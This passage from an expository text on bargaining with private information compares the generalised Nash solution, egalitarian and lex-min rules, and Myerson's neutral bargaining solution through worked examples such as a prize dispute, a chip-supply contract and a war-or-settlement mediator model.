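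The solution also depends on the probabilities of the types. If only one party in five is strong, the strong type's gain has an exponent of only 0.2, yet the solution rises to a = 1. Two strong parties meet in just 4 per cent of mediations, so breakdown hurts weak types only slightly. They expect 0.486 instead of 0.5, and strong types expect 0.536. If four parties in five are strong, two strong parties meet so often that breakdown hurts strong types too, and the solution is the coin toss.

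### Adding payoffs instead of multiplying gains

A utilitarian mediator maximises the sum of the payoffs that the two parties expect before they learn their types. Breakdown lowers this sum, so the mediator chooses a = 0.

Van Damme and Lang repeat Holmstrom and Myerson's criticism that this rule does not deal properly with fairness between types of the same party. Moving from a = 1 to a = 0 takes 0.0375 from a strong type and gives 0.0875 to a weak one. A bargainer who does not yet know their type would accept that exchange, but one who already knows they are strong gets nothing in return.

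De Clippel links the generalised Nash solution to both the utilitarian and egalitarian principles. For every problem, there is exactly one way to rescale each type's payoff so that the same truthful rule maximises the expected sum of the rescaled gains and makes them equal. That rule is Myerson's 1979 solution. For the prize, we can multiply the strong type's gains by 0.7 and the weak type's by 0.3, the weights used earlier to prove interim efficiency. Every value of a then gives the same sum, 0.175, which no truthful rule can exceed. Only a = 2/3 also splits the sum evenly, giving each type a rescaled gain of 0.0875.

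### Objections to the generalised Nash solution

Van Damme and Lang's example with a curved frontier counts against the splitting axiom, because in that example the mediator can reward strength efficiently only if the strong type is split into two or more types that differ only in their labels.

Splitting a type causes fewer problems for the generalised Nash solution than for rules that require ex post efficiency. If there is only one strong type, the mediator can randomly assign one of the split types' names to each party that reports strength, then apply the rule used for the split types. Each type's expected payoff is the same as when the names were real, and truthful reporting is still optimal. Splitting a type therefore does not expand the set of expected payoffs that truthful rules can achieve, and the generalised Nash solution depends only on that set and the probabilities. The two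 cases differ in ex post efficiency because, when the mediator assigns the names, two strong parties face a 50/50 lottery worth 0.5 to each, although both would prefer the compromise worth 0.7.

Weidner (1992), in *The generalized Nash bargaining solution and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, examines whether axioms still single out the solution when the payoffs come from truthful mechanisms instead of Harsanyi and Selten's game. They do if the types are independent, as in the prize problem, but Harsanyi and Selten's axioms do not work if the types are correlated. We can still maximise the product in that case. If the parties are of opposite types 90 per cent of the time, the maximum is at a = 0.43. A strong party then gets the prize with probability 0.64 against a weak one, and about 2 per cent of mediations break down. This outcome looks sensible, although the original axioms no longer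 support it.

The solution can also fail to reward a party for something valuable. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, consider a laptop maker and a risk-averse chip supplier dividing a profit. Each privately knows whether its own hardware will be old or new. Both will see all the hardware when the contract takes effect, so neither can gain by lying. If the maker's components are old, the profit is $12 million with either chip. If they are new, it is $15 million with a new chip and $9 million with an old one. A new chip therefore raises the average profit from $10.5 million to $13.5 million.

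Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays the supplier $4 million in every case. The maker does not know which chip is coming, so a dollar promised to either type of supplier lowers its expected payoff equally, and the product is largest when both types get the same amount. De Clippel and colleagues also model the bargaining itself. Each side proposes a contract and then decides whether to insist on it at some risk of disagreement. Under mild conditions, as this risk shrinks, the equilibria that are efficient in the limit lead to Myerson's neutral solution, which pays more for a new chip, rather than to Harsanyi and Selten's. Their result covers only private information that later becomes verifiable, and disagreement payoffs often do not become verifiable.

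Zeng and colleagues accept Nash's product for known types but argue that an arbitrator should apply it differently. In the cost-sharing example, Myerson's solution gives player 2 an expected loss of $4.39 when player 1 has the low value, because player 2 sometimes pays $100 for a project worth $90. Player 2 accepts this in advance because the high value is much more likely. But Zeng and colleagues think the award would damage the arbitrator's reputation once player 1's value became known. They therefore require that each player expect at least as much as from no agreement, whatever the true types are.

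Zeng and colleagues also change what the arbitrator maximises. Myerson's product uses each type's gain averaged over its possible opponents. Their arbitrator instead takes the logarithm of Nash's product for each pair of types and maximises the average of these logarithms, weighted by the arbitrator's own estimates of how likely each pair is. These estimates may differ from the players', for example if the arbitrator has investigated the case. When the chance of the high value is 80 per cent, their arbitrator drops the project about 30 per cent of the time after a low report. When the chance is 20 per cent, the arbitrator never drops it, and player 1 pays a fifth of the time whatever the report.

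In the prize problem, Zeng and colleagues' criterion gives a value of about 0.06 for a, so only 1.5 per cent of mediations break down. The average of the logarithms falls without limit as two strong parties' gain approaches zero, and a better share against weak opponents cannot make up for this, as it can in Myerson's version. A party that has to decide whether to join, knowing only its own type, cares about its average payoff, which favours Myerson's version. An arbitrator who has to defend each award afterwards has more reason to follow Zeng and colleagues.

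### Equal gains for every type

With known types, equal gains and Nash's solution gave the same division of the prize. To carry equal gains over to private information, van Damme and Lang require the parties' interim gains to be equal whatever their types:

U₁(t₁) − t₁ = U₂(t₂) − t₂ for all t₁ and t₂.

A strong party 1 must then gain as much as a weak party 2, who must gain as much as a weak party 1, who must gain as much as a strong party 2. All four types therefore gain the same amount, g.

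In the prize problem, an honest strong party expects 0.40 + g and an honest weak party expects 0.15 + g. If a weak party claims to be strong, it gets what a strong party would get, except that breakdown is worth 0.25 less to it. Let B be the probability of breakdown after a report of strength. The false claim is worth 0.40 + g − 0.25B, so honesty pays only if

0.15 + g ≥ 0.40 + g − 0.25B, or B ≥ 1.

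The talks must therefore always end in disagreement when a party reports that it is strong. A strong party then gets only its fallback, so g is zero and weak types cannot gain either. Even two weak parties must disagree, although a coin toss would give each of them 0.35 more than disagreement. The only rule that gives every type the same gain is the one that always ends in disagreement.

Van Damme and Lang's Proposition 5 covers the division of a surplus when the parties may have money. If every pair of types can occur, no mechanism is both efficient and egalitarian. If types are also independent, an egalitarian mechanism ends in disagreement for every pair of types, except possibly when both parties have their lowest fallback. Without money, no type gets more than its fallback.

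Money lets weak parties pass on to strong ones some of what they gain when two weak parties meet. In van Damme and Lang's example, the fallback is worth 0.10 to a weak party and 0.40 to a strong one, and one agreement is worth 0.30 to each party. Two weak parties accept this agreement, and talks between all other pairs break down. A weak party that meets a strong one pays it 0.10, so every type gains 0.05 on average. The same scheme would work for the prize if money had the same value to everyone. Two weak parties would toss a coin, a weak party would pay 0.175 to a strong one, and every type would gain 0.0875 on average. But three quarters of the mediations would fail. A coin toss without payments gives strong types a gain of 0.10 and weak types 0.35, so both would prefer it to the equal-gains scheme.

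A fixed ratio of gains other than 1 does not help, because all types of the same party still have to gain the same amount. With independent types, the argument about false claims therefore applies unchanged. Van Damme and Lang's Corollary 5 shows that when the frontier is linear and every pair of types can occur, no proportional mechanism is efficient, however the types are correlated.

However, correlation can make the loss much smaller. If the parties are of opposite types 90 per cent of the time, a = 0.45 is enough to deter false claims. Every type then gains 0.223, and only about 2 per cent of mediations break down.

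The mediator could also require equal gains only between the two parties who meet. With independent types, this means giving a strong party Nash's share against a weak one, which is possible with a = 5/7. Two weak parties then gain 0.35 each, a strong and a weak one 0.225 each, and two strong ones 0.029 each. A strong type still expects to gain less than a weak one, but only because its meetings create less surplus. For problems with money, De Clippel suggests dividing each type's gain by the total surplus it expects the mechanism to create, and maximising the smallest of these ratios. Applying this idea to the prize gives the same rule, and every type expects half the surplus.

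### More options and the smallest gain

When types are known, a common argument for equal gains is monotonicity, meaning that nobody should lose when more agreements become possible. De Clippel proves that with private information, no rule can be both monotonic in this sense and interim incentive efficient, even if the parties have unlimited money.

The proof uses an example with two people. Each can work ten hours and privately knows whether they produce 1 or 2 units an hour, which are equally likely. If they can work only on their own fields, every efficient truthful rule has both of them work all ten hours. A less productive person gets 10 and a more productive one 20, apart from a fixed payment between the two people. If they can work only on a joint field that yields 3 units for each hour they both work, each gets 15 whatever their type, again apart from a fixed payment.

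Now suppose they can choose between the fields. Monotonicity requires at least 15 for a less productive person and at least 20 for a more productive one. Over two people with two types each, these minimums add up to 70, since the fixed payments cancel out. But total output is at most 40 when both are highly productive and 30 otherwise, or 32.5 on average, so the four expected payoffs can add up to at most twice that, 65, which is short of the required 70. If outsiders could observe output, this conflict would disappear here, because a contract could make the more productive person share the proceeds.

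Egalitarian equivalence is a related idea of fairness, under which everyone is as well off as they would be with the same reference bundle. De Clippel, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2011), in *Egalitarian Equivalence under Asymmetric Information*, find that an interim version is compatible with interim incentive efficiency if truthful mechanisms can implement every feasible allocation rule, but may not be otherwise.

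De Clippel avoids the conflict by requiring monotonicity only where the mediator can move payoff from any type of one person to any type of another without hurting the remaining types. Together with axioms similar to those behind the complete-information egalitarian solution, this weaker condition points towards the interim lex-min rule, which makes the smallest gain of any type as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the prize problem, strong types always have the smallest gain, so the rule chooses a = 1.

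| How the mediator chooses | a | Strong type's gain | Weak type's gain | Overall breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected sum (utilitarian) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues' criterion | 0.06 | 0.102 | 0.345 | 1.5% |
| Generalised Nash product | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.292 | 16.7% |
| Equal gains for each pair of types | 0.71 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 17.9% |
| Lex-min | 1 | 0.138 | 0.263 | 25% |
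| Equal gains for all types | none | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Most of these criteria require comparing the two parties' payoffs. If we doubled the numbers that represent party 1's payoffs, a utilitarian mediator would favour party 1, and a lex-min mediator would favour party 2. The generalised Nash product and Zeng and colleagues' criterion would still select the same rules, because doubling a party's gains multiplies the product by a constant. A mediator who has no common scale for the parties' payoffs can therefore use only these two criteria.

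## Myerson's neutral bargaining solution

The generalised Nash solution weighs one type's gain against another's loss according to how common the types are. Myerson's 1984 paper starts from what each party would demand if it could dictate the mechanism. For the prize, this gives a = 1, the rule that strong types like best. Under this rule, two strong parties never agree.

### What a dictator would demand

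In Myerson's trading example, the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. If the seller could dictate the terms and the buyer could only accept or refuse, either type of seller would ask $100, and only a buyer with the higher value would accept. On average, a seller with a value of $0 would gain $50, and one with a value of $80 would gain $10. A buyer who could dictate would offer $0, and would gain $50 on average with a value of $100 and $10 with a value of $20. If a coin toss decides who dictates, a weak party therefore expects $25 and a strong one $5. One of the two interim incentive efficient plans described earlier gives the same payoffs.

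Myerson's random-dictatorship axiom covers cases like this one. If it is clear what each party would demand as dictator, and a 50-50 lottery between the two demands is interim incentive efficient, that lottery must be one of the solutions.

It can be hard to predict what a privately informed dictator would demand. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* gives the example of a seller who alone knows the quality of an object. A low-quality object is worth $0 to the seller and $5 to the buyer, and a high-quality one is worth $5 to the seller and $10 to the buyer. The buyer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of high quality, so the object is worth $7 to the buyer on average. A seller with a low-quality object would prefer to insist on a price of $7. A seller with a high-quality object would do better under another plan, in which the seller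 charges the buyer's full value but sells a high-quality object only half the time. This plan gives the high-quality seller $2.50 instead of $2, but the low-quality seller $5 instead of $7.

If the seller insisted on $7, the buyer could infer that the quality was low and refuse, but the buyer would accept the other plan whatever they inferred. Myerson calls a plan a strong solution if it is safe in this way and no other feasible plan is at least as good for every type of the dictator and better for at least one. Some problems have no strong solution.

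In the prize problem, each party has a strong solution in Myerson's sense. A dictator of the strong type offers its opponent a 0.15 chance of the prize, which a weak opponent accepts and a strong one refuses, and expects 0.625. A dictator of the weak type offers 0.40, which both types accept, and expects 0.60. If a coin toss decides who dictates, a strong type expects 0.5125 and a weak type 0.4375. The truthful rule with a = 0.5 gives them more, 0.519 and 0.456, so random dictatorship is inefficient here and Myerson's random-dictatorship axiom does not apply directly.

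### Adding outcomes to the problem

The same difficulty can arise when types are known. In another of Salamanca's examples, a buyer values an object at $10 and its seller at $0, but the seller pays a 60 per cent tax on any income above $5. A seller who dictated the price would charge $10 and keep $7 after tax, while a buyer who dictated it would pay nothing. Tossing a coin for the right to dictate gives the seller $3.50 on average and the buyer $5. A price of $5 gives each of them $5, which is better for the seller and no worse for the buyer.

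Without the tax, random dictatorship would give each party $5 on average, which the parties can also achieve with the tax. If $5 each is the fair outcome of this larger problem, then by Nash's condition on removing alternatives it should also be the fair outcome of the smaller problem with the tax.

The extension axiom applies this reasoning to private information. As Kim explains it, suppose we could add outcomes to a problem, without changing the disagreement outcome, so that the parties would settle for payoffs arbitrarily close to those from some mechanism in the original problem. Then they should also settle for that mechanism without the added outcomes.

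We have to choose the added outcomes carefully. Truthfulness constraints reduce what the parties can achieve, much as the tax does, but a new outcome may give the mediator a new way to deter lies. A mechanism that was efficient in the original problem may then be inefficient in the larger one. Myerson therefore adds outcomes that let the parties transfer a modified payoff, called virtual utility, without making the original mechanism inefficient.

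Myerson's remaining axiom, probability invariance, concerns beliefs. Suppose a party thinks strong and weak opponents are equally likely, and expects a rule to give it a gain of 0.20 against a strong one and 0.10 against a weak one. Its average gain is 0.15. Now suppose it thinks strong opponents are half as likely, but under every rule its gains against them are twice as large and its gains against weak opponents are a third smaller. Its average gain from each rule is unchanged, so it would make the same choices in both problems, and the axiom requires them to have the same solution.

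The generalised Nash solution does not satisfy this axiom because its exponents are the types' probabilities, which can change while every type's payoffs from every rule stay the same. Probability invariance also lets us convert a problem with correlated types into an equivalent one with independent types. Types are independent in Kim's model, so Kim uses only the other two axioms.

Myerson proved that the neutral solutions form the smallest set that satisfies all three axioms. A mechanism is therefore neutral if every solution concept that satisfies the axioms includes it. Every bargaining problem with two parties and finitely many types and outcomes has at least one neutral mechanism.

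### Virtual utility

Myerson, in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, describes virtual utility as real utility that exaggerates a type's difference from the types that might imitate it. Let u(d, t) be type t's gain over disagreement from outcome d, and let p(t) be the probability of that type. Its virtual utility is

v(d, t) = {[λ(t) + Σ α(s|t)] u(d, t) − Σ α(t|s) u(d, s)} / p(t),

where the sums run over the party's other types s. The number λ(t) is the weight on type t's payoff in the weighted sum that the mechanism maximises. The multiplier α(s|t) belongs to the constraint that type t must not gain by claiming to be type s. It measures how much the weighted sum would rise if the mediator could relax this constraint slightly, so it is zero if the constraint does not bind. The second sum reduces a type's virtual utility from any outcome that would also attract its imitators.

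In the prize problem, the weights are 0.7 for the strong type and 0.3 for the weak type, as in the earlier proof of efficiency. The only binding constraint is the one that stops a weak party from claiming to be strong, and its multiplier is 0.2. The strong type's virtual utility is therefore (0.7 × its own gain − 0.2 × a weak type's gain from the same outcome)/0.5. The weak type's virtual utility is (0.3 + 0.2)/0.5 times its own gain, which equals its real gain.

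| Outcome for the party | Strong type's gain | Strong type's virtual gain | Weak type's gain, real and virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the prize | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Other party gets the prize | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong type's virtual gains equal those of a party whose disagreement payoff is 0.50 instead of 0.40. Disagreement therefore hurts a strong party less in virtual utility than in actual utility.

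The virtual surplus of a pair of types is the largest total virtual gain the pair can get. Two weak parties have a virtual surplus of 1 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.70. A strong and a weak party have 1 − 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, whichever of them gets the prize. Two strong parties have 1 − 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, even though their real surplus is 0.20, because the mediator must deter weak parties from claiming to be strong.

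### Warranted claims

Write V(t₁, t₂) for the virtual surplus of a pair of types. A neutral solution has to meet two conditions, besides being truthful and acceptable to the parties. For every pair of types, it must select only outcomes that give the full virtual surplus:

v₁(d, t₁) + v₂(d, t₂) = V(t₁, t₂).

It must also give each type at least its warranted claim, which Myerson derives by splitting the virtual surplus equally. For party 1, the claims ω solve

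{[λ(t₁) + Σ α(s|t₁)] ω(t₁) − Σ α(t₁|s) ω(s)} / p(t₁) = Σ p(t₂) V(t₁, t₂)/2,

where the sum on the right runs over party 2's types. The left side is the formula for virtual utility with claims in place of gains. The mechanism is neutral if every type's expected gain is at least ω(t). In some problems, the right weights approach zero for some types, so the exact theorem asks only that the gains come arbitrarily close to such claims.

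For the prize, a weak party is equally likely to meet a weak or a strong opponent, so half of its virtual surplus is on average

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.2625.

The weak type's virtual and real gains are the same, so this is its warranted claim. For a strong party, the average is 0.5 × 0.175 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.0875, and the equation becomes

(0.7 ω(strong) − 0.2 × 0.2625)/0.5 = 0.0875,

so ω(strong) is 0.1375.

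These are the gains at a = 1. Any smaller a gives the strong type less than its claim. No other truthful symmetric rule can give both types more, because the weighted sum of the claims, 0.7 × 0.1375 + 0.3 × 0.2625 = 0.175, is the highest any such rule can reach.

The result is equivalent to applying Nash's solution to the virtual fallbacks, which are 0.50 for a strong party and 0.15 for a weak one. Two weak parties toss a coin, and a strong party gets the prize with probability (1 + 0.50 − 0.15)/2 = 0.675 against a weak one. Two strong parties have no virtual surplus to divide, so the rule may end their talks. It has to do so every time, because otherwise a weak party would gain by claiming to be strong to get the 0.675 share.

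The calculation also shows how the conditions relate to random dictatorship. Suppose we add outcomes that let the parties transfer virtual utility. A dictator can then take the whole virtual surplus and leave the other party with its fallback. A strong dictator gains 0.275 and a weak one gains 0.525. Each party dictates half the time, so a strong party gains 0.1375 on average and a weak one gains 0.2625. The mediator can provide these average gains without the added outcomes.

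### How the solution treats strong and weak types

Under the neutral solution, one mediation in four ends in disagreement, compared with one in six under the generalised Nash solution. The neutral solution gives the same result as the lex-min rule but, unlike that rule, needs no common scale for the parties' payoffs, because its weights adjust when the units of either party's payoffs change.

A mediator who could verify the fallbacks would apply Nash's solution to every pair, giving a strong party an average gain of 0.1625 and a weak one 0.2875. The neutral solution gives each type 0.025 less, so strong and weak types share the loss from breakdown equally. Under the generalised Nash solution, strong types gain 0.0375 less than they would with verified fallbacks, while weak types gain slightly more. Compared with verification, a coin toss moves 0.0625 from strong types to weak ones. If we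 regard verified fallbacks as the fair starting point, the neutral solution is the only one of the three that stops weak types from benefiting from the mediator's inability to check their reports.

However, weak types can lose a lot from this. Let d again be the gap between the two fallbacks and e the surplus that two strong parties lose if they disagree. When both types are equally likely, the neutral solution is the coin toss if 2d is at most e and a = 1 otherwise, with nothing in between. Lowering the weak fallback from 0.30 to 0.29 switches the solution from the coin toss to a = 1, so the talks break down whenever two strong parties meet. Compared with the coin toss at a weak fallback of 0.29, this raises a strong type's gain by 0.0025 and lowers a weak type's by 0.0525. The generalised Nash solution would still be the coin toss.

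The neutral solution is less extreme if the parties' fallbacks are strongly negatively correlated. Suppose again that the parties are of opposite types 90 per cent of the time. The weights are now about 0.51 and 0.49, because a strong type gains nearly as much from a higher a as a weak type loses. The warranted claims are about 0.209 for a strong party and 0.237 for a weak one, corresponding to a = 0.40. A strong party then gets the prize with probability 0.625 against a weak one, as it would if types were known. Only 2 per cent of mediations break down, because two strong parties rarely meet.

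Kim found the same preference for strong types in the model where the only outcomes are war and a fixed settlement. The neutral solution there is the efficient mediator under whom war is most likely. Parties who did not yet know their types would like this mediator least. In an experiment by Kim and Lim (2026), reported in *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice*, subjects did not choose the neutral mediator more often than the one who made peace most likely. The next section considers why informed parties might still end up with the neutral mediator. The parties may also refuse to carry out a breakdown that hurts them both, which the section "When the mediator can only recommend" discusses.

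### A project and an asset

Myerson's 1984 paper includes a problem about sharing the cost of a project, like the example in the previous section. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, uses a version in which the project costs $10 and is worth $10 to the uninformed party. To the informed party, it is worth $10 with probability 90 per cent and $5 otherwise.

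If the informed party could dictate, it would make the other party pay for everything. It would then gain $10 if its value were high and $5 if it were low, and the other party would gain nothing. If the uninformed party could dictate, it would make the informed party pay. An informed party with the low value would refuse, so the uninformed party would gain $9 on average. An equal lottery between these demands gives the uninformed party $4.50 on average and the informed party $5 if its value is high and $2.50 if it is low. Salamanca shows that this lottery is interim incentive efficient, so it is the neutral solution. If the value is high, the parties toss a coin to decide who pays. If it is low, the uninformed party pays half the time, and otherwise they drop the project.

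The generalised Nash product gives a similar result, with $4.50 for the uninformed party, about $5.06 for the high type and $2.25 for the low type. After a low report, the mediator drops the project 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the neutral solution. As in the prize problem, the neutral solution involves more breakdown but helps the type that others would like to imitate, here the party with the low value.

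*Neutral Bargaining in Financial Over-The-Counter Markets* (Kim, 2018) applies the solution to a dealer who wants to sell an asset to a trader. Only the dealer knows whether the asset is good or bad and whether holding it is costly for him. The trader always values the asset more than the dealer does, so trade is always efficient. Kim compares the neutral mechanism with an efficient one that sets the price halfway between the two parties' values, as Nash's solution would if both parties knew the dealer's information.

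| Dealer's type | Probability | Value to dealer | Value to trader | Neutral price | Chance of trade | Halfway price | Chance of trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad asset, costly to hold | 0.4 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
| Bad asset, free to hold | 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 25 | 67% |
| Good asset, costly to hold | 0.2 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 17% | 40 | 17% |
| Good asset, free to hold | 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 17% | 45 | 11% |

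The neutral mechanism is again an equal lottery between what the dealer and the trader would each demand. A dealer who values the asset at 40 bargains as if she valued it at 50, to distinguish herself from the type at 30, which would like to imitate her. The types at 20 and 30 likewise bargain as if their values were 30 and 50, respectively. Only the type with the lowest value uses its real value, because no other type wants to imitate it.

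All other dealers gain more from the neutral mechanism than from the halfway price, but the trader gains 4 instead of about 5.4. Trade occurs 60 per cent of the time under the neutral mechanism and 64 per cent under the halfway price. Kim recommends the neutral price for such markets, arguing that halfway prices are fair only in real values, which do not account for the dealer's need to guard against imitation. Someone who does not accept virtual utility as a standard of fairness has little reason to prefer the neutral price.

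### A bargaining game that leads to the solution

The axioms describe what a reasonable agreement should look like. In *Analysis of two bargaining problems with incomplete information*, Myerson (1985) also presents the neutral solution as a guide to what sophisticated and equally able negotiators are likely to do. Justifying this prediction requires a model of the negotiations themselves.

De Clippel and colleagues study a game that provides one for private information that later becomes verifiable. After both parties have proposed contracts, each privately decides whether to insist on its own or accept the other's. If both accept, either contract is equally likely to take effect. If only one insists, its contract will probably take effect, but the talks may fail. If both insist, the talks fail. The model also covers negotiations in which offers can get lost or acceptances can arrive late,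 and the main results extend to a war of attrition, in which the parties take turns deciding whether to concede and every delay reduces their payoffs.

De Clippel and colleagues study equilibria in which both parties are conciliatory, and let the risk of failure shrink towards zero. The outcome approaches Nash's solution when types are known, and when they are private, some sequence of equilibria always approaches an interim efficient contract. If the frontier is smooth and a mild further condition holds, every interim efficient contract approached in this way is a neutral solution. The equilibria cannot approach an inefficient contract if a party's proposal is taken as evidence only about what that party knows. This is a strong result, because bargaining games with private information on both sides often have so many equilibria that little can be predicted from them.

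The laptop example shows how the neutral solution differs from Nash's and from Harsanyi and Selten's. If the mediator applied Nash's solution to each pair of types, the risk-averse chip supplier would get a third of the actual profit. Depending on the maker's other components, that would be $4 million or $5 million for a new chip and $3 million or $4 million for an old one. The supplier would bear an unnecessary risk, since the risk-neutral maker could pay a fixed amount instead. Harsanyi and Selten's solution removes this risk by paying $4 million for either chip. The neutral solution also removes the risk, but it rewards the better chip. It pays a third of the average profit that the supplier's type of chip generates, which is $4.5 million for a new chip and $3.5 million for an old one.

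This gives only limited support to the neutral solution in the prize problem. If the fallbacks became verifiable, the mediator could use Nash's shares without any breakdown and would not need to choose a. De Clippel and colleagues leave unverifiable information for later work.

Kim (2020), in *A Noncooperative Foundation of the Neutral Bargaining Solution*, studies a game in which the parties select the mechanism, and does not assume verifiability. Every interim incentive efficient mechanism can arise in equilibrium, and the usual ways of ruling out implausible equilibria do not narrow the set. Only the neutral solution survives a stricter test, which requires an equilibrium to be coherent.

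### More than two parties

For two parties, the neutral solution agrees with the conditional random dictatorship that Salamanca proposes as a general principle. One party is chosen at random as dictator and may demand any mechanism that the others would accept. If the average result is inefficient, we look for an efficient mechanism that random dictatorship would produce in some extended version of the problem.

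The approaches differ when there are more than two parties, because some of them could reach an agreement without the others. Myerson extended the neutral solution to this case in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*. The extension uses the Shapley value, a rule that pays each player the average amount they add to the groups they could join, but it divides virtual surplus instead of money. It assumes that each smaller group commits in advance to what it would do if the others refused to cooperate.

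Salamanca's 2018 paper argues that this can overpay an informed party. Suppose a third person joins the project, which costs $10 and is worth $10 to each of players 1 and 2. To player 3, it is worth $10 with a probability of 90 per cent and $5 otherwise, and only player 3 knows which. Any two players can carry it out. Players 1 and 2 know each other's values, so they could split the cost and gain $5 each. If player 1 dealt with player 3 instead, the neutral solution would give player 1 only $4.50. Player 3 therefore looks like the least attractive partner.

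Myerson's extension nevertheless gives players 1 and 2 about $3.33 each. Player 3 gets $3.33 if their value is high and $1.67 if it is low. Doubt about player 3's value does not reduce player 3's share, which equals the other players' shares when the value is high. A lottery in which each player is equally likely to dictate to the others gives the same payoffs, since it does not depend on what players 1 and 2 could do on their own.

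Salamanca traces the problem to the threats that the extension allows, such as a threat by players 1 and 3 to agree on a project for which player 1 pays everything. The extension gives this threat full weight because it depends only on a group's total virtual surplus, not on how the members would divide it. But player 2 has no reason to believe that player 1 would accept such a deal. Salamanca's alternative requires the agreement within every smaller group to be fair as well, which lowers player 3's payoff. In some problems, no agreement meets this requirement. Salamanca concedes that intuitions about the example may differ and recommends keeping both solutions. Myerson's extension is easier to defend if the players negotiate before any smaller group could form and expect all three to agree.

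The extension can also give a useful party too little. In an example by de Clippel, a seller has an object that is worth nothing to them, and a buyer values it at $90 with a probability of 80 per cent and at $30 otherwise. Without help, a seller who could dictate the terms would ask $90 and trade only with the buyer who values the object at $90, gaining $72 on average. A buyer who could dictate the terms would pay nothing. The neutral solution is an equal lottery over who dictates, which gives the $90 buyer an average of $45, the $30 buyer $15 and the seller $36.

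If a broker can verify the buyer's value, a seller who dictates the terms could use the broker to charge each type of buyer its full value and gain $78. The broker's service is therefore worth up to $6 to that seller, but under Myerson's extension the broker gets nothing and the seller gets $39.

Conditional random dictatorship instead lets the buyer and seller refuse when the broker dictates and fall back on their two-party solution, which has an average total of $75. The broker can therefore take at most $3 of the $78. Each of the three dictates a third of the time, so the broker expects $1, the seller $38 and the two types of buyer $45 and $15. Only the seller pays for the commission, and only the seller gains from verification. But in the project example, Salamanca finds that conditional random dictatorship is open to the same criticism as Myerson's extension.

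## Which mediator informed parties would choose

The parties have to agree on a mediator before any of these rules can be applied, and by then each usually knows its own type. Suppose one candidate for the prize problem always tosses a coin, and another uses the neutral solution, under which two strong parties never agree. A strong party expects 0.50 from the coin toss and 0.5375 from the neutral solution, while a weak party expects 0.50 and 0.4125. Arguing for the coin toss therefore makes a party look weak. If the parties end up with the neutral mediator anyway, the other party will claim to be strong whatever its type. The party that argued for the coin toss then gets the prize with probability 0.325, less than if it had kept quiet.

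Kim calls this problem information leakage. It would not arise if the parties chose before they learned their types. Each would then expect 0.50 from the coin toss and 0.475 from the neutral rule, and could openly favor the coin toss without revealing private information.

### Choosing without revealing anything

Parties can negotiate over a mediator in many ways, but Myerson showed in 1983 that we can ignore most of the differences. Suppose two weak parties would hire mediator A, and any other pair would hire mediator B. Every pair could instead hire the same third mediator without discussion. This mediator asks for their types in confidence, then applies A's rule to two weak parties and B's rule to any other pair. The parties now tell the mediator what they would otherwise have revealed to each other. Myerson called this the inscrutability principle. Like the revelation principle, it simplifies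 the analysis, because we can assume that both types of a party agree to the same mediator.

Each party must therefore compromise between what it wants and what it would want if it were the other type. A strong party cannot press for a high risk of breakdown, nor a weak one for a low risk, without revealing its type. The principle does not determine where the compromise will fall. Myerson's neutral solution uses axioms to determine it. Another approach is to ask which rules would survive a vote.

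### Rules that survive a secret vote

Holmstrom and Myerson proposed such a test in their 1983 paper comparing notions of efficiency. The parties already have a rule, and someone offers them another. They vote in secret and switch only if both approve. A rule is durable if, for every alternative, the vote has an equilibrium in which the parties never both approve the switch.

Suppose the parties have agreed on the coin toss and someone proposes the neutral rule. Weak parties vote against it. A strong party's vote matters only if its opponent approves, and an opponent who approves is presumably strong too. Two strong parties would each get 0.40 under the neutral rule, instead of 0.50 under the coin toss. Strong parties should therefore also vote against the neutral rule, even though they prefer it on average.

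If the parties start with the neutral rule, a strong party votes against switching to the coin toss, because an opponent who wants to switch is probably weak and the neutral rule gives a strong party 0.675 against a weak one. The parties would therefore switch only if both were weak, and two weak parties toss a coin under both rules. So neither rule can displace the other.

According to Kim, Holmstrom and Myerson proved that every problem with finitely many types and outcomes has at least one durable rule that is interim incentive efficient. If only one party has private information, every interim incentive efficient rule is durable. Many rules can therefore pass the durability test. To narrow the choice, Kim changes what the parties learn from a failed vote.

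### War or a fixed settlement

Kim's 2014 draft became *Interim Third-Party Selection in Bargaining* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2017). Its main model is the one mentioned earlier, in which the only outcomes are war and a fixed settlement, and a strong state would rather fight a weak one than settle. The two states' types are independent, either state can start a war, and war always reduces their total payoff.

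For example, suppose the settlement gives each state 5. A war between two states of the same type leaves each with 2. A war between a strong state and a weak one leaves the strong state with 6 and the weak one with 1. If 40 per cent of states are strong, a strong state that does not know its opponent's type expects 4.4 from war and prefers to settle, but it would fight if it knew that its opponent was weak.

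Kim proves that symmetric, interim incentive efficient mediators never let two weak states fight. These mediators differ in y, the probability of war between a strong and a weak state, and y also determines how often two strong states must fight. In this example, two strong states never need to fight, and y can take any value from 0 to 1. A strong state's expected payoff is 5 + 0.6y and a weak state's is 5 − 1.6y. A weak state that claimed to be strong would avoid war with strong opponents but risk it with other weak ones, and its expected payoff would be only 5 − 1.8y.

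The neutral solution is unique in this model. In this example it sets y at 1, so a strong state and a weak one always fight, and 48 per cent of disputes end in war. A strong state expects a payoff of 5.6 and a weak one 3.4. Among efficient mediators, this one is the best for strong states and the worst for weak ones, and none causes more war. Before learning its type, a state expects 4.28 from this mediator and 5 from one who always settles. A mediator who maximised a weighted sum of the types' payoffs would choose certain war between unlike states only if the strong type had at least 73 per cent of the weight, although only 40 per cent of states are strong. Myerson calls this property the "arrogance of strength", meaning that a party bargains as if it were strong and could dictate the terms, even when strong types are rare.

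With the same payoffs, the result depends on how common strong states are:

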